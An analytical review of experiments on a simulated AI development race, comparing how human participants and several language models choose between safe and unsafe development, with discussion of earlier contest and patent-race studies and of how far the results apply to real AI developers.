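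Still, I think the copying is probably real. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas often use tit for tat, copying the other player's previous move. The finding therefore has support from outside this experiment, while the other exploratory results mostly do not.

Together, these predictors leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on the human data, using both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Its balanced accuracy on decisions it had not seen was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

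### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The title of the human study attributes unsafe development to falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying. The regressions measure position as the number of steps a participant is ahead, so a negative coefficient means that people play Unsafe more when they are behind.

In the full regressions, the coefficient on position gives its effect only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. It is −0.296 (p = 0.048) in the version that includes each participant's first move and −0.238 (p = 0.113) in the version without it, so only the first is significant at the 5% level, and only barely. For any other history, the effect of position is this coefficient plus the coefficients for how that history changes the effect. After a participant's own Unsafe move, for example, the version with the first move adds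 0.466, so the effect becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170. The following table shows the effect for all four histories.

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead, without first move | With first move | Change in the odds of Unsafe, with first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 | 19% higher |
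| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The pattern in the title appears clearly only after both players have played Safe, which happened in a minority of cases. After a participant's own Unsafe move, being ahead is associated with more Unsafe play instead. Only the sum in the top row has its own significance test, so the other three are less certain. In the regressions that use a single coefficient for every history, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but this isn't significant at the 5% level.

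Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so those in the lead are disproportionately people who like playing it. This could explain the reversal even if a lead doesn't make people reckless. Pham and colleagues calculated that human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Because Fernández Domingos and Han didn't randomly assign leads, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

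A player who is behind also has another reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can play Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 per round at no risk. Suppose a nine-round race has a maximum setback risk of 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who starts Safe and then plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 for certain. The rival wins the prize but averages only 11.8 because it faces the full 90% risk. Players who are behind could therefore choose Unsafe either because they fear losing or because they have accepted that they will lose.

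### Earlier experiments on contests

Economists began testing contest theory in the laboratory decades before anyone applied it to AI. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, had participants choose a level of effort instead of doing actual work. Under a piece rate, choosing more effort earned more money, while in a tournament it raised the chance of winning. According to *Incentives and compensation schemes*, this was one of several experiments that compared how well different pay schemes could bring about the same level of effort. Tournament theory predicted average effort fairly well, but behaviour varied widely between identical tournaments. Behaviour in the AI race varies just as widely, but theory does not accurately predict the average.

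In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two people who each choose a safe or a risky strategy at the same time, where one may start with a lead. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on how correlated the outcomes of the two risky strategies are. If the two gambles always turn out the same way, a leader can protect its lead by gambling when the follower does, but if they are independent, the leader may prefer to play safe. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Being ahead therefore does not necessarily make an AI developer cautious, because a leading company whose rivals use similar methods might have a reason to take the same risks they do.

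People may also learn to take fewer risks, though slowly. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, studied a setting in which any risk was excessive. Participants took less risk as they gained experience, but still took too much. The researchers attribute the improvement to trial and error rather than to any understanding of the strategic situation. Trial and error is little help to a developer that may not get another chance after its first serious error.

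Patent-race experiments measure spending, and their results on leaders and followers are mixed. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found only limited support for Harris and Vickers' theory of patent races. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and investment mostly didn't change with the gap between players as the theory predicted. The race also didn't become a near-monopoly as one player's lead grew. Players who were level invested more near the end of a race, but Zizzo thinks this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as a race progresses.

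Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behaviour closer to the theory. Each participant played ten races, starting some level with their opponent and others ahead or behind, and chose no, low or high effort in each period. When both players invested, each also learned a little from the other's research. Players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least.

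Followers in the patent race invested less, while followers in the AI race seem at least sometimes to have taken more risks. These findings are compatible because the costs differ. A loser in a patent race never recovers the money it invested, whereas an Unsafe move in the AI race raises a follower's income immediately and costs it nothing unless it wins. A real developer that falls behind could cut both its budget and its precautions.

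Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players in a patent race could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI developers behave the same way, an agreement made early in the race may be hardest to keep when the systems are most dangerous.

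### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared 340 of the human participants with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The title calls the models frontier systems, but five of the seven are small, cheap versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. The table shows how often people, the evolutionary model at its main setting and five of the language models played Unsafe. The human figures leave out the first round.

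| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. Two players who always make the same choice as each other earn slightly more from Unsafe when the risk is 10% and far more from Safe when it is 90%, so this policy suits a player facing a copy of itself. The policy could come from reasoning about the game or just from reacting to the risk figure in the prompt.

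Most of the models had a narrow range of behaviour. Pham and colleagues compared the histories of play in the first five rounds of every race and found eleven groups of similar histories, all of which included people. Three mostly Safe groups contained 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories, and all of Opus 5's fell into two groups that began with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because half of its histories didn't fit any group. It still played Unsafe about as often as people did, so a matching average is weak evidence that a model behaves like a person.

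The best predictor of a player's next choice also differed between models. For Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. These comparisons are hard to interpret when a model plays its own copy. Both copies of Opus 5, for example, follow the risk figure, so each seems to be responding to the other even if neither is.

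It isn't clear that the models understood the race either. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models they compared with people, which may well be better at arithmetic.

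The wording of the prompt strongly affected how models played. When Pham and colleagues presented the same game to Qwen through eight different stories, it never played Unsafe in the story about technology but played it up to about a third of the time in others. They also gave some models one of six descriptions of their company executive's attitude to risk. Models played Unsafe more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how often they played Unsafe.

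Only the two small OpenAI models played races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players. Extra players also change the payoffs, because they divide a market of fixed size. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 0.33 per round with three players and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. Even for these two models, the figures therefore don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the changed payoffs.

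This study provides little evidence about how companies or governments would behave, because a simulated AI race could turn out mostly safe or mostly reckless depending on which language model was used or how one sentence of the prompt was worded. The results matter more for a company considering letting such models make strategic decisions, since two models from the same developer played the same three-player race in almost opposite ways.

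### How far the human results apply to AI developers

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger in their human experiment, but participants hardly responded to it. Every participant had a rival. No group chose between Safe and Unsafe without one, and in no group did second place pay nearly as much as first. The experiment therefore can't show that competition made anyone less careful, although the behaviour fits that explanation.

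The participants also had equal ability. Playing Safe moved any player one step and playing Unsafe moved them one and a half, so a gap opened only when players chose differently. A player one step behind could draw level by playing Unsafe twice while their rival played Safe, but could never gain on a rival who always played Unsafe. Stafford and colleagues worry about developers with fewer chips or weaker researchers, and the experiment therefore can't show how such developers would behave.

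The small stakes are a less obvious problem, because in theory multiplying every payoff by the same amount changes nothing. A setback cost participants a bonus of a few pounds at most, and they still received £2 for taking part. Someone may gamble with a bonus but refuse the same odds when they could lose a company or a life. A setback was also hardly worse than losing, relative to the prize. A player who was always Safe against an always Unsafe rival earned 5.4, while a setback left a player with 0. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, this is a race with very high enmity, where theory predicts the least care. If a real disaster would be far worse than defeat, these results may overstate how reckless developers would be.

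Other features of the experiment could make developers look more careful than they are. Participants saw every move as soon as the round ended and could respond in the next one. They also knew exactly how much each Unsafe choice added to their risk. An AI company learns of its rivals' progress late and has to guess how dangerous its own system is, so copying rivals may work differently there. A company can match a rival's restraint only if it knows about it, and it may hear rumours that a rival is rushing sooner than it gets proof that a rival is being careful.

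The biggest difference is that a setback harmed only the player who caused it. Participants had no reason to care whether their rival was safe, and couldn't ruin anyone else by hurrying. With a shared hazard, players would bear part of their rival's risk as well as their own, which could discourage careful players. But some people might slow down to avoid ruining a stranger. Fernández Domingos and Han could test which tendency is stronger by rerunning the race with some pairs in which one player's setback wipes out both players' earnings.
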